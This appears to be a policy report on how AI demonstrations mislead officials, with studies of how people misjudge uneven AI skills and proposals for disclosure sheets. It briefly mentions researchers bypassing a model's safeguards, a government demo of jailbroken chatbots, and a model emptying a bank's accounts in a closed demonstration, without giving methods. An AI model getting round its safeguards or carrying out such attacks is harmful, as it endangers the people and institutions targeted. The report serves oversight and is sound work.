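| Machine translation, 1954 | A computer translating about sixty Russian sentences | Choice of tasks, human help | Too high, then too low after the 1966 report | US agencies funded research, then cut it | Fair for Soviet research, weak for total US spending |
| Humanoid robots, 2017–2026 | Robots talking, serving drinks and doing kung fu | Human help, choice of tasks | Too high, mainly among the press and investors | Saudi Arabia announced citizenship for Sophia; British MPs questioned Pepper | Weak; the EU debate on robot personhood began before Sophia's appearances |
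| Face recognition, 2018 | Software falsely matching 28 members of Congress | Choice of tasks (one setting, no true matches), baseline | Accurate for one product at its default setting, too low for the best systems | Cities and states restricted police use | Weak; opposition was already under way |
| Chatbots, 2023 | A cloned voice, talk of chemistry, a bar exam score, fake images | Choice of tasks, number of attempts, baseline | Too high for chemistry and the bar exam, about right for voices | Senators proposed rules; Biden signed an executive order | Some for Biden, from his own aide; weak for Congress |
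| GPT-5, 2025 | A modest model and a botched launch | Baseline | Too low | Two White House advisers dismissed forecasts of much stronger AI | Weak; the main policies came first |
| Mythos and Fable, 2026 | A bank theft behind closed doors; a way past Fable's safeguards | All four for the theft, baseline for the bypass | Unclear for the theft, probably too high for the bypass | The Commerce Department restricted both models | Strong for the bypass, none for the theft |

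Only the June 2026 order is clearly linked to a demonstration, since the government acted the day after Amazon's chief executive told Bessent about the bypass. In the other cases, either the timing suggests the demonstration did not have a large effect, or the evidence of any effect is an outsider's guess or an aide's remark.

People who watched the scripted robots thought a machine was answering a question when it was probably reading out a prepared line, and one honest sentence from the organisers would have corrected them. In most of the other cases, people were right about what they saw. The 1954 computer did translate the sentences, Rekognition did produce 28 false matches, and Amazon's researchers did get past a safeguard. People went wrong when they extended the result to other Russian texts, other face recognition software, or the dangerous skills behind the safeguard. Honesty about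 the demonstration can't fully prevent this mistake, because people are drawing conclusions about tasks they weren't shown.

Expectations influenced how people reacted to GPT-5 and DeepSeek's R1, and may also explain whether people overrated or underrated the system in other cases. The 1954 computer did better than people expected, and they overrated it.

We can't infer from famous cases how often demonstrations mislead, because a demonstration that leaves everyone with an accurate impression rarely becomes famous. In these cases, it is also hard to separate the effect of the performance from the effects of politics, money and press coverage. Experimenters can avoid both problems by showing people an AI's work and asking what they expect it to do next.

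### From one answer to the next

Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, measured how seeing a language model's answer to one question changes people's expectations about its answer to another. Online respondents read a question and estimated the chance that an unnamed model would get it right. They then saw how the model had answered a different question and could revise their estimate. The researchers drew 16,347 questions from 79 standard test tasks and collected 18,972 of these before-and-after estimates.

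For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people didn't change their estimate. They don't think, for example, that how well a model answers questions about a television sitcom has any bearing on its arithmetic. The researchers had to search for pairs that did change people's minds, and trained BERT, a small language model, to predict them. Given one pair that changed people's beliefs and one that didn't, BERT picked out the one that did about 81% of the time, so people generalise selectively and in a fairly consistent way. It also predicted that a wrong answer would change someone's mind 46% of the time and a right answer only 32%.

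The language models often broke the pattern people expected. Llama-2 70B, for example, worked out an economic quantity correctly but failed at plain arithmetic. It also kept track of football players swapping positions in one problem but not in an almost identical one.

A more capable model can therefore give worse results in use. Suppose model A can do only arithmetic, and its user realises this. Model B can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus, which is simpler, and its user concludes that it can do all three. If B's user gives it equal numbers of all three kinds of problem, it gets a third of them wrong, while A gets everything right because its user gives it only arithmetic.

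Vafa and colleagues looked for this effect in eight real models. If $y$ is 1 when the model is right and 0 when it is wrong, and $b$ is the chance of success that a person gives it, they scored each prediction as

$$\ell_\alpha = yb + \alpha(1-y)(1-b),$$

and rescaled the average to lie between 0 and 1. A larger $\alpha$ puts more weight on the model's wrong answers. It corresponds to a cautious user who relies on the model only when $b$ is at least $\alpha/(1+\alpha)$. For a user with a threshold of 50%, GPT-4 had the best score of the eight, 0.569. For one with a threshold of 99%, it had the worst, 0.379.

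Vafa and colleagues conclude that the largest models can induce false confidence where mistakes are costly. At the 99% threshold, the much weaker Alpaca scored best, with 0.392, but its lead over GPT-4 was small, and GPT-4 was still ahead at 90%. The score at 99% depends almost entirely on the questions a model got wrong, so it is close to the average doubt people would have had about those questions. They would have given GPT-4 roughly a 62% chance of answering the questions it got wrong correctly, and Alpaca 61%. By this measure, people trusted every model too much on the questions it was going to fail, and GPT-4 failed fewer questions. The beliefs in this part of the study are BERT's predictions of what people would think, not people's own answers.

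### Judging AI by human difficulty

People commonly explain unfamiliar things by analogy with themselves. They do this with technologies whose workings they can't see because their knowledge of themselves is always available. *Stop Making Unscientific AGI Performance Claims* (2024) cites a 1944 experiment by Heider and Simmel in which people saw human-like stories in the random movements of simple shapes.

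Dreyfuss and Raux (2024), in *Human Learning about AI*, tested a more precise version of this idea, that people assume whatever is hard for a person is hard for an AI too. This assumption would make some results look far more informative than others. Suppose an able person passes an easy test 99% of the time and a hard one 50% of the time, while a weak person passes them 80% and 5% of the time. If we start with even odds that a person is able, a pass on the hard test raises the chance to 91%, and a failure on the easy one lowers it to about 5%. A pass on the easy test would raise it only to 55%, and a failure on the hard one would lower it only to 34%.

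This reasoning works well for people, and it explains why both an Olympiad medal and bad advice about walking to a repair shop make such an impression. But it leads to the wrong conclusion about a machine for which different tasks are hard.

Dreyfuss and Raux gave 414 multiple-choice school mathematics problems to people and to the GPT-3.5 version of ChatGPT. ChatGPT got 82% right and people got 67%, but how hard a problem was for people had no detectable relation to whether ChatGPT solved it. The researchers then paid other participants to predict the results. For every 10 percentage points by which a problem was harder for people, participants lowered their estimate by 6.5 points when predicting a person and by 3.2 points when predicting ChatGPT, so they seem to have only partly understood that a problem's difficulty for people didn't predict ChatGPT's results.

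Participants also overreacted to single results, as the researchers expected. They lost more confidence in ChatGPT after it failed a problem if the problem was easy for people, and gained more after it solved one if the problem was hard for people.

In another experiment, participants could learn from experience as they made 60 choices between a human and an AI. Humans solved 78% of the easy problems and 23% of the hard ones, while the AI solved 66% of both. At the end, participants chose who should do ten more problems of each kind. Assigning the easy problems to humans and the hard ones to the AI would give 14.4 correct answers on average, compared with 13.2 for the AI alone and 10.1 for humans alone.

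Half the participants dealt with an AI that had a name and appeared to type its answers, and the other half with a plain "black box". The two groups saw the same quality of work, but 34% of the first group gave the AI everything, compared with 15% of the second. In the first group, 55% made the best choice, compared with 73% in the second. No public demonstration of a humanoid robot has included a comparison of this kind. With 117 participants, the experiment gives at most a rough idea of the effect's size, and a name on a screen is a much weaker human cue than a face or a body.

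Dreyfuss and Raux also ran a study outside the laboratory, using a chatbot that answers parents' questions. They showed current and expecting parents real but useless answers from the chatbot. Some were understandable mistakes, such as advice on where to fit a car seat when the parent had asked which brand to buy. Others were strange, as if the chatbot had recommended baby food instead. Other parents had rated the two kinds equally unhelpful. Even so, 49% of those who saw the understandable mistakes chose a link to the chatbot over one to parenting articles, compared with 39% of those who saw the strange ones. Most of the chatbot's answers were very useful, so the strange mistakes put people off a good product, much as an embarrassing public failure might.

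### Expecting one general intelligence

People sometimes expect AI to be less uneven than a person, so the assumption that AI is like a person can't be the whole explanation. In *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI*, Kelly, Kumar and colleagues (2023) had 203 online workers answer sets of 12 trivia questions on art history, video games, cities and mathematics. After each set, the workers estimated their own score and that of either another person or an AI. The researchers chose AI systems and people with similar scores on each topic, so any difference between the estimates for AI and for people came from the workers' beliefs.

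Workers who got no feedback thought the AI had beaten them by 3 questions out of 12 on average, and that another person had beaten them by 0.8. The other workers, who learned the true scores after every set, still expected the AI's abilities in the four topics to rise and fall together much more than a person's, although the real pattern was nearly the same for both. Kelly and colleagues call this a "general intelligence" bias.

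After the first round with a weak AI, workers lowered their estimates of its ability by similar amounts in all four topics, even though they had been underestimating it in mathematics and video games. Likewise, disappointment with one product, GPT-5, lowered people's expectations of the whole field.

People may also expect an AI to choose as they would, a tendency that *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025) documents and calls self-projection. In the trivia study, by contrast, people's opinion of their own ability influenced their estimates for the AI less than their estimates for another person. People seem to draw on several ideas of what AI is like, and which one they use probably depends on the task and on how the AI is presented.

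### An experiment that found less

The most recent of these experiments, *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026), gives some reason for doubt. It showed 577 American adults ten attempts by an AI tool to draw diagrams. Depending on the group, one, three or five attempts failed, and the failures were on either the simplest diagrams or the most complex. Participants then bid real money for the chance to use the tool themselves, which would earn them 50 cents if it produced the right diagram.

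The average bid fell as the number of failures rose, from 27 cents after one failure to 24 after three and 21 after five. The researchers had also predicted that bids would be clearly lower after failures on simple diagrams than after failures on complex ones, but the averages, 23 and 25 cents, were not significantly different. They did find a clear difference in a questionnaire about how well participants expected AI to perform, so the simplicity of the failed diagrams may have affected people's opinions without affecting what they would pay.

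This result is uncertain enough that the real effect on bids could be about three cents, as large as the effect of two extra failures in ten. The design also made the pattern unusually easy to see, because the diagrams appeared roughly in order of difficulty and participants got a summary of the results. Anthis and colleagues suggest that people may not mind strange failures as long as they can tell where the tool will fail. Viewers can't tell that from a single demonstration.

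The bids also suggest that people adjusted too little to the failure rate. Someone who cares only about the average payoff should bid 45 cents if they expect a 90% chance of success and 25 cents if they expect 50%. Actual bids fell by only 6 cents between those two groups, instead of 20. Other factors could explain this, since participants had to write their own instructions to the tool and may have disliked risk. But the result is consistent with the possibility that officials who learn a success rate will give it too little weight.

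### No safe zone of easy tasks

People judge AI by how hard a task is for humans, which would be less of a problem if AI were dependable on tasks humans find easy. Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, using 32 models, including GPT-4, from three families. The tasks were addition, anagrams, geography, science questions and practical jobs such as reformatting a list.

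How hard people find a question was a useful guide on average, as every model family got fewer answers right on harder questions. But with few exceptions, the models made mistakes on even the easiest questions. Most of the improvement from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 came on questions of medium or high difficulty. A model that could add 50-digit numbers might fail when asked to "Add 3913 and 92" but succeed when given "3913 + 92 =".

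The newer models also refused or avoided fewer questions, and often gave a plausible wrong answer instead. People asked to check the answers frequently accepted wrong ones. They could reliably catch errors only in easy additions and a wider range of anagrams, where checking is simple. An audience at a demonstration is usually less able to catch errors because it has less time to check.

Zhou and colleagues did not cover models that reason step by step before answering, which have since become standard. *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* (2025), by researchers at Google DeepMind and Princeton, extended the finding to the reasoning models of mid-2025. Among other tests, the researchers rewrote famous puzzles so that the answer became trivial. The models often failed these versions even though they could solve differently worded problems that needed the same logic, so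 the failures came from the familiar wording rather than a lack of that logic.

Two studies from 2026 suggest that how hard people find a question is becoming a poorer guide to whether a model will get it right. *KCSAT-ML* (2026) compares models with the national error rates on ten years of mathematics questions from South Korea's university entrance exam. Giving models more computing time to reason changed which questions they got right as well as how many. Some recovered on the hardest questions, while others overthought and did worse. In *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026), models that reasoned for longer wrote more on the competition problems that people find hard, but their errors matched those problems less and less. Long reasoning therefore gives observers little reason to expect a wrong answer, though they might expect one.

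The models of late 2026 probably no longer show many of the failures in these studies, which leaves fewer chances for people to be misled. But if the remaining failures are less related to what people find difficult, non-experts will find them harder to predict. Mineault and colleagues call our intuitions about how AI skills carry over between tasks "dramatically off the mark", though they did not test people's intuitions.

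### Wrong answers that read well

Professional expertise only partly protects people from misjudging what AI can do. When the working paper on the jagged frontier came out in September 2023, there was almost no rigorous field evidence on how generative AI affected professional work, according to Harvard Business School's *What a Landmark AI Study Tells Us About When to Trust* (2026). The paper's final version, *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues, 2026), reports an experiment with 758 Boston Consulting Group consultants that used the April 2023 version of GPT-4.

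About half the consultants worked on a new shoe product, a task the researchers had checked was within GPT-4's abilities. Those with the AI completed 12% more of the 18 tasks, worked 25% faster and wrote better answers. The other half advised a company on which of its brands had the most potential. The spreadsheet looked complete but pointed to the wrong brand unless the reader noticed details in the interview notes. Without AI, 84.5% of consultants chose correctly, compared with 70.6% of those given the AI and 60% of those given both the AI and a short training in how to use it. Across the two AI groups, the average loss was 19 percentage points. The extra loss with training could be chance, but the training clearly did not solve the problem.

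The researchers designed the second task to be hard for GPT-4, so the 19-point difference doesn't measure how much AI would harm consulting work in general. The result does show that skilled people can fail to notice when AI isn't helping with a task, even in their own field.

Judges who did not know the correct answer also rated how coherent and persuasive the advice was. They rated advice written with AI higher, even when it was wrong. Dell'Acqua and colleagues estimate that a wrong recommendation written with AI scored about 7 out of 10, while a correct one written without AI scored about 6. A minister who reads a briefing or watches a chatbot answer questions is in much the same position as those judges.

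Experience does not always correct these misjudgments. In the trivia study, people still rated the stronger AI systems above equally good humans after 16 rounds of feedback. *The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) argues that people both overestimate and underestimate AI, and that repeated use can't fully remove these errors. It cites a 2026 experiment in which unreliable AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident. It also cites Dietvorst and colleagues (2015), who found that people avoided an algorithm after seeing it make forecasts, even when they had seen it beat a human.

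### Would officials make the same mistakes?

None of these experiments tested legislators, ministers or their advisers. The participants were online workers, parents and consultants, and most of them judged answers to short questions with money or time at stake, not public policy. Officials may reason differently, though generalising from one group to another is usually better justified with people than with AI.

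Officials have some advantages over the participants in these experiments, since they can question the people who built a system, as the MPs did with Pepper, and have technical agencies to advise them. But they may see only one demonstration, whereas the participants saw ten or sixty results, and they seldom find out whether their judgement was right. The consultants' results also suggest that intelligence and good training aren't enough to prevent misjudgements. On balance, I expect officials to make the same kinds of mistake, but this evidence doesn't show how often, or whether good advice corrects them.

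### Other explanations for what officials did

Officials may also cite a demonstration to support a view they already hold. This explains several of the cases better than a mistaken inference does. Blumenthal had called his hearing before he played the cloned voice, and Sacks had argued for the same export policy for months before GPT-5. Murphy is the clearest example, because when researchers corrected his claim about chemistry, he kept his conclusion that handing so many human functions to AI could be disastrous. This suggests that the conclusion had never depended on the claim. Such demonstrations can still matter, because they may persuade colleagues and voters who had no firm view.

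Lobbying is harder to separate from demonstrations, because the people who arrange them usually want something. Dostert wanted research money, and the ACLU wanted a moratorium. In June 2026 the bypass reached Bessent through the chief executive of one of the country's largest companies, and the same finding from an unknown researcher might have had no effect. Officials also had a financial reason to agree to the August 2025 deal on chip sales, whatever they thought of GPT-5, because the government would get a share of the revenue. A decision that follows a demonstration is therefore weak evidence of what officials believed, though these cases don't establish that lobbying mattered more than the demonstrations.

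Officials can also act on a vivid warning without misjudging anything. Suppose an attack would cause a loss $L$, a precaution costs $C$, and the precaution lowers the chance of an attack from $p_0$ to $p_1$. On average the precaution is worth taking if

$$(p_0 - p_1)L > C.$$

When a possible loss is a thousand times the cost of a precaution, the precaution only needs to lower the chance of that loss by a tenth of a percentage point to be worth taking. Bessent and Powell's warning to the banks, which took little effort, easily passes this test.

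The same rule gives less support to the order against Fable and Mythos 5. The rule depends on how much the precaution lowers the risk, not on how large the risk is, and the two sides never agreed on how much the bypass would have helped an attacker. A frightening demonstration gives officials some idea of $L$, but to estimate $p_0 - p_1$ they need to know what attackers could do without the model.

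## What a demonstration should disclose

The people who arrange a demonstration often know, or could quickly find out, what attackers or anyone else could do without the model. They also know who helped and how many attempts failed in rehearsal. Since a 1965 case about shaving cream, US law has required advertisers to be honest about some of this. That law protects buyers, so legislators who want the same honesty will probably have to ask for it.

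### Sandpaper and plexiglass

Colgate-Palmolive made three one-minute television commercials to convince viewers that its shaving cream, Rapid Shave, could soften even sandpaper. The announcer promised proof while someone put the cream on what looked like sandpaper and immediately shaved it clean. The surface was plexiglass with sand on it. Real sandpaper of the kind it imitated had to soak for about 80 minutes before it could be shaved.

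The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces a federal ban on deceptive practices in commerce, objected to both the false speed and the plexiglass. By the time the case reached the Supreme Court, Colgate was defending only the plexiglass. It argued that buyers care whether a product works, not how an advertiser shows that it does. Real sandpaper would also have looked like plain coloured paper on the televisions of the time. An appeals court had twice refused to enforce the FTC's order about props.

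In *Federal Trade Commission v. Colgate-Palmolive Co.* (1965), Chief Justice Earl Warren sided with the FTC. He assumed for the sake of argument that Rapid Shave could shave sandpaper and that Colgate had run an experiment to check. The commercials still gave viewers the false impression that they were watching that experiment themselves. Warren compared this to inventing a celebrity testimonial or a testing agency's certificate. In each case, the seller falsely tells buyers that they don't have to take its word.

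Advertisers may still use props. Warren gave the example of a commercial in which actors happily eat mashed potato that looks like ice cream. This is acceptable because the advertiser isn't offering the potato as evidence about the ice cream. The commercial would be deceptive if it invited viewers to see the ice cream's rich texture for themselves. Colgate complained that telling viewers about a simulation would be impractical. Warren doubted this, and added that if advertisers could not show such tests truthfully on television, it was the wrong medium for them.

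Under the ruling, a false impression counts as deceptive if it could affect someone's decision to buy, and a committee deciding how to regulate a model isn't buying it. Legislators benefit indirectly when a company shows them the same film as its customers, but the ruling probably doesn't cover a private demonstration for legislators. Other laws punish lying to Congress, but a presenter who runs a real system on a carefully chosen task and doesn't mention the failed rehearsals hasn't lied.

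Warren's reasoning applies to legislators at least as well as to buyers. Legislators also trust a demonstration because they saw it with their own eyes, and they have less chance to discover a mistake than someone who buys a tube of Rapid Shave and soon learns how well it works.

The FTC's order was also limited to the undisclosed use of a mock-up or prop, so it would not cover a company that films twenty genuine attempts and releases only the one that succeeded.

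### Google's Gemini film

In December 2023 Google released a video in which its new AI model, Gemini, seemed to chat live with someone who was drawing a duck, hiding a ball in a cup and playing a game with a map. Windows Central's *Fake Gemini hands-on video shows Google's sleight of hand* explains that Google had given Gemini still frames from the footage and written prompts that supplied context, then added the narration afterwards.

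The film resembles the Rapid Shave commercials in both respects. Gemini did respond to the images, but not in the conversation viewers thought they were watching. Google also cut the waiting time, much as Colgate had cut the 80-minute soak.

Unlike Colgate, Google disclosed some of this. The law firm Kelley Drye notes that the film opened with the words "Sequences shortened throughout". The video's description, which viewers had to click to expand, said Google had reduced the delays and shortened Gemini's answers. A viewer who read both notices would still have believed Gemini was following live video and speech. Viewers had to follow a link to a blog post to learn how Google had made the film.

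The National Advertising Division, the advertising industry's own watchdog, examined whether the film accurately showed how Gemini responded to voice and video, and how fast. After the inquiry, Google unlisted the film, so it no longer appeared in search results.

### Tesla's self-driving film

In October 2016 Tesla released a film of a Model X driving from a house in Menlo Park, California, to the company's headquarters in Palo Alto. According to its caption, the person in the driver's seat was there only "for legal reasons" and the car was driving itself. Musk wrote that the trip involved "no human input at all".

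In July 2022, Ashok Elluswamy, Tesla's director of Autopilot software, testified about how the film was made in a lawsuit over the 2018 crash that killed Tesla driver Walter Huang. *Tesla video promoting self-driving was staged, engineer testifies*, a Reuters story carried by KSL, reports that Tesla had mapped the route in 3D beforehand. Drivers took control during test runs, and a car that was supposed to park itself hit a fence. When a lawyer asked whether the film showed what a production car could do at the time, Elluswamy answered, "It does not." He said the intent was to portray "what was possible to build into the system". Fortune (2023) adds that neither Tesla nor Musk had mentioned these mistakes, either in the film or in public comments.

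Filming a prototype is acceptable if the caption identifies it as one. Tesla filmed a real car on real roads, without a prop like Colgate's plexiglass, and its caption was literally true if nobody touched the controls during the filmed trip. But viewers could easily conclude that they could buy a car that did the same, which makes the video more like Colgate's false claim about speed than its use of a prop.

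The testimony doesn't establish that Huang saw the film or relied on it. Federal investigators concluded that his distraction and Autopilot's limitations probably caused the crash.

### California's case over two names

A product's name can raise the same false expectations as a film. In November 2023 California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) accused Tesla of misleading buyers with the names "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability", because the cars could not drive themselves. From May 2021 Tesla's website had described a system designed to make trips "with no action required by the person in the driver's seat".

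Tesla replied that the DMV had known about the names since 2014 and 2016 without acting, and that the case violated its right to free speech, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Tesla's response to the DMV's false-advertising allegations* (2023). An administrative judge ruled against the company and proposed suspending its licences to make and sell cars in California for 30 days. The DMV accepted the findings on 16 December 2025 but reduced the penalty, according to its *DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law* (2025). It put the manufacturing suspension on hold permanently and gave Tesla 60 days to avoid the sales suspension.

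Tesla stopped using "Autopilot" in its Californian marketing and kept both licences, according to the California DMV's *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension* (2026). It had already changed the other name to "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)". Electrek (2026), an electric vehicle news site, thought this was about the best result Tesla could have hoped for. Tesla nevertheless asked a Los Angeles court in February 2026 to overturn the decision, which it said "wrongfully and baselessly" labelled it a false advertiser (Konnath, *Tesla Says Calif. DMV 'Baselessly' Called It A False Advertiser*, 2026). The suit appears to still be pending.

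In a separate case, a federal appeals court ruled on 16 October 2026 that thousands of Californian buyers could not sue Tesla as a group over its claim that its cars had the hardware for full self-driving. Claims Journal's *Appeals Court Blocks Class Actions Over Tesla's Self-Driving Claims* (2026) explains that the buyers couldn't show they had all seen the claim. The court did not decide whether the claim was false.

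Both cases suggest that officials can't rely on the courts to correct a misleading demonstration. California took four and a half years to rule on wording from May 2021, while the Commerce Department restricted Fable and Mythos 5 a day after Bessent heard about the bypass. It is also hard to prove later what people saw, especially after a closed-door demonstration with no public record. A short written disclosure at the time of the demonstration would help with both problems.

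### A one-page sheet

The sheet below is this reference's own synthesis, not a legal requirement or industry standard. It lists the seven facts that people most often lacked in the six cases. The last column applies them to the closed-door demonstration in which, according to Garbarino, Mythos emptied accounts at a bank.

| Item | What the presenter should state | The bank demonstration |
|---|---|---|
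| Choice of task | Who chose the task and the target, and when | Anthropic gave the instruction; publicly unknown who chose the target |
| Attempts | How many times the system tried this task, including rehearsals, and how often it succeeded | At least one success; total publicly unknown |
| Human help | Everything people did, including preparation, hints and discarding bad answers | Publicly unknown beyond the instruction |
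| Conditions and defences | Whether the target was real, a copy or a mock-up; the exact model version; the access it started with; which defences were on | Publicly unknown |
| Cost | Money and time per success, counting the failures | Publicly unknown |
| Other models | How an older model and a rival did on the same task with the same help | Publicly unknown |
| Nearest failure | The most similar task that the system usually fails | Publicly unknown |

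Anthropic's executives gave the committee's members a live demonstration of Mythos at a closed-door briefing in May, according to Government Executive (2026). That may be the session Garbarino described, though public reports don't confirm it. An aide who attended the May briefing said it had reinforced the urgency of giving federal agencies access to advanced models. If the "Other models" row showed that an older model could have found the same flaw, the agencies could start with that one.

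Anthropic seems to have given some of the details on the sheet at an earlier demonstration. In July 2025 an employee showed House members a simulated attack based on the 2017 breach of the credit agency Equifax, and told them the target was a replica network built with researchers at Carnegie Mellon University. This comes from Citizen Portal's *Anthropic shows simulated Equifax-style cyberattack to illustrate AI dual‑use risks* (2025), an AI-written summary that may contain errors. If the summary is right, the employee answered one of the main questions in the "Conditions and defences" row in a single sentence.

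The cost has to include failed attempts, because a presenter could otherwise quote only the price of the successful run. If each attempt costs $c$ and succeeds with probability $p$, a success costs $c/p$ on average. An attack that costs $500 per attempt and works one time in five costs about $2,500 per success.

The last row is probably the most useful, because people go wrong mainly by assuming that a system that succeeds at one task will succeed at similar ones. Google DeepMind's figures for the robot that could usually unscrew a light bulb but seldom screw one in are a good example of what to report. A presenter could evade the question by naming an unsurprising failure, so the committee's staff should suggest candidates. For the bank, an obvious candidate is the same attack with fraud monitoring switched on.

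Critics who demonstrate a failure should fill in the sheet too, but put the nearest success in the last row. The ACLU would then have had to raise the threshold to 99% and report how many of its 28 false matches remained.

Many presenters would rather leave parts of the sheet blank. A committee can make the sheet a condition of the invitation without a new law. If members also treat a blank as a bad sign, presenters with good answers will have a reason to fill it in.

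### Letting someone else choose or run the test

A committee can get better evidence by choosing the tasks itself. Suppose an independent expert writes a list of 40 tasks, and a company says its model can do 36 of them when it can really do only 20. If the company picks five tasks to show, it will pick five that work. If the members draw five by lot, the chance that the model does all of them is

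$$\binom{20}{5}\Big/\binom{40}{5} = \frac{15{,}504}{658{,}008} \approx 2.4\%.$$

A model that could do 36 of the tasks would have a 57% chance of succeeding at all five. So five successes on tasks drawn at random are about 24 times as likely if the company is right as if the model can do only 20. If the company picks the tasks, five successes are equally likely in both cases, so they don't help to decide between the two. The calculation assumes that the model always succeeds or always fails at a given task. If the model is less consistent, the members should also ask for several attempts at each task.

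The list is important because legislators who make up tasks on the spot may ask trick questions or ones that any model could answer. But even an improvised request can expose a fraud, as when the group that showed excellent translations from Pravda in 1961 refused to try any other Russian text.

A committee can also ask someone other than the developer to run the demonstration. In April 2026 a Department of Homeland Security research centre showed House members "jailbroken" AI models, which had their safety restrictions removed. The session was interactive, according to the House Committee on Homeland Security's *House Lawmakers Get a Chilling Demo of 'Jailbroken' AI* (2026).

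The centre studies how terrorists use new technology, so it has reasons to pick alarming examples even though it wasn't selling a model. Independent presenters should therefore fill in the sheet too. For a jailbroken chatbot, the most important comparison is with what a terrorist could already find using a search engine.

The AI Security Institute's tests of Mythos Preview come closer to what legislators need, because the institute reported the number of attempts, which defences the tests lacked, and other models' results. Independent testers still depend on developers for access and sometimes get a different version from the one customers will use, so the sheet has an entry for the exact version tested.

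### Objections to disclosure

People often don't read disclosures. Google put its fullest explanation of the Gemini film behind a link, and a journalist writing about Pepper missed the warning that the answers were scripted. Even people who know a success rate may give it too little weight, as the experiment with AI-drawn diagrams suggests. A disclosure sheet in a folder of briefing papers would probably do little good. Before they start, presenters should state the number of attempts and any human help. Staff should get the sheet a few days earlier, since even one person who has read it can ask about anything left blank.

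Nobody has tested whether this particular sheet would improve officials' judgement. A fairly cheap test would be to show two groups the same demonstration, give only one group the sheet, and ask both to predict how the system will do on similar tasks.

Some details are dangerous to publish, most obviously the name of a real bank with an unrepaired flaw. A low cost per success might also encourage criminals to try an attack, and a rival model's success might show them which model to use. But most entries can be harmless. An attacker gains very little from reading "a copy of a real bank's software, with the flaw since repaired" or "four successes in nine attempts".

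For the rest, a company can give the committee a confidential version and write "withheld" on the public one, so that outsiders at least know what is missing. The committee's Democrats have already asked for a classified briefing with Anthropic, according to CyberScoop. But independent experts can't check information that is kept secret from them.

Dry reports can fail to convey a real danger. Raw Story reported that Garbarino thought 95% of his colleagues didn't understand what was going on, although the AI Security Institute had already published detailed results on Mythos. Demonstrations can reach people who will never read an evaluation, so the sheet should accompany demonstrations, not replace them. Even then, people may remember only the spectacle, as they did with the train and the nuclear flask.

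Presenters can avoid this by including some of the missing information in the demonstration. Anthropic could have let a small, cheap model attack the same bank straight after Mythos, then had Mythos try again with fraud monitoring switched on. This would have been just as vivid, and the members could have seen how much more the new model could do and whether an ordinary defence stopped it.

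## How to report uneven skills to non-experts

Many officials who never see a demonstration judge AI systems by a single benchmark score. An average over hundreds of tasks is much better evidence than one demonstration, but it hides how uneven a system's skills are. Several research groups have therefore proposed capability profiles, which give a separate result for each skill. These profiles are more informative than a single score, but it is unclear how well non-experts would understand them.

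### Whose average?

Suppose a model scores 95 in coding, 90 in mathematics and 40 in office administration. On a benchmark that gives these skills weights of 45%, 45% and 10%, its overall score is

$$0.45\times 95 + 0.45\times 90 + 0.10\times 40 = 87.25.$$

For a local council whose work is 10% coding, 10% mathematics and 80% administration, the same three results average

$$0.10\times 95 + 0.10\times 90 + 0.80\times 40 = 50.5.$$

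Both calculations are correct, but a council that bought the model because of the 87 would be badly disappointed.

The choice of weights can also reverse a ranking. A rival model that scores 70 in all three skills would score 17 points lower than this model on the benchmark but almost 20 points higher at the council. If a buyer divides its non-administrative work evenly between coding and mathematics, the rival is the better choice whenever administration makes up more than 43% of the total.

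Real benchmarks have a similar bias. In *Toward Agent Benchmarks That Reflect Human Work*, Zora Wang and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon and Stanford compared the tasks in tests of AI agents with statistics on American work. The tests generally emphasised software development, while most people's work is more varied.

The size of the error follows a simple rule. If a system's failure rate on tasks of type $i$ is $L_i$, the benchmark gives that type the weight $w_i$, and it makes up a share $v_i$ of the user's work, then the user's failure rate exceeds the benchmark's by

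$$\sum_i (v_i - w_i)L_i.$$

A benchmark score overstates how well a system will perform for users whose work includes more of the tasks it is bad at than the benchmark does. The score can also understate performance. A software company, for example, might get better results than the benchmark suggests.

Gans (2026), in *Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, concludes from this effect that an organisation may want to audit its mix of tasks before it commits to a system, and that providers should report results by category so that each customer can apply its own weights. Gans also concludes that knowing the mix changes which improvements are worth paying for. Ten more points in administration would raise the model's benchmark score by one point and the council's average by eight, so a developer that watches only the benchmark has little reason to make that improvement.

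### The value of knowing where a system fails

In *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, Gans (2026) calculates the value of such information. The model places tasks along a line, with similar tasks close together. The AI has the right answer at scattered points and estimates the answers in each gap by drawing a straight line between the points on either side. The true answers drift randomly between those points, so the AI's expected error is zero at the known points and largest halfway between them. The expected squared error, averaged across a gap, is proportional to the gap's length.

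Gans compares this to a bridge whose long spans sag and whose short spans are stiff. If the spans alternate between 2 and 8 metres, their average length is 5 metres. But someone crossing the bridge spends 80% of the walk on the long spans, so the average length of the span they are on is $0.2\times 2 + 0.8\times 8 = 6.8$ metres. Statisticians call this the inspection paradox. When the known points are scattered at random, the gap around a typical task is twice as long as the average gap.

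Suppose that using the AI on a task in a span of $X$ metres is worth $1 - X/6$, so that using it on spans longer than 6 metres does more harm than good. A user who can't tell the spans apart loses about 0.13 per task on average and should refuse the tool, although it looks safe judged by the engineer's average. A user with a map of the spans would use the same AI only on those shorter than 6 metres and gain about 0.13 per task, averaged over all tasks, including those done without it.

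Doubling the number of known points would shorten the spans to 1 and 4 metres. The AI would be more accurate everywhere, but the user would still spend 80% of the time on the longer spans. Gans gives this as one reason scores can rise while surprising failures continue.

The inspection paradox applies to a benchmark only if its designers, like the engineer, give each gap equal weight. If they drew test items at random from the tasks people do, the items would fall into long gaps as often as users do, and the average would be right for the typical user. The argument about different users' weights holds either way, and is probably the more useful of the two for an official. A map is also valuable either way, and Gans warns that learning it from experience is slow when tasks differ in many ways at once, which is a good reason for providers to publish one.

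### Rating AI against people

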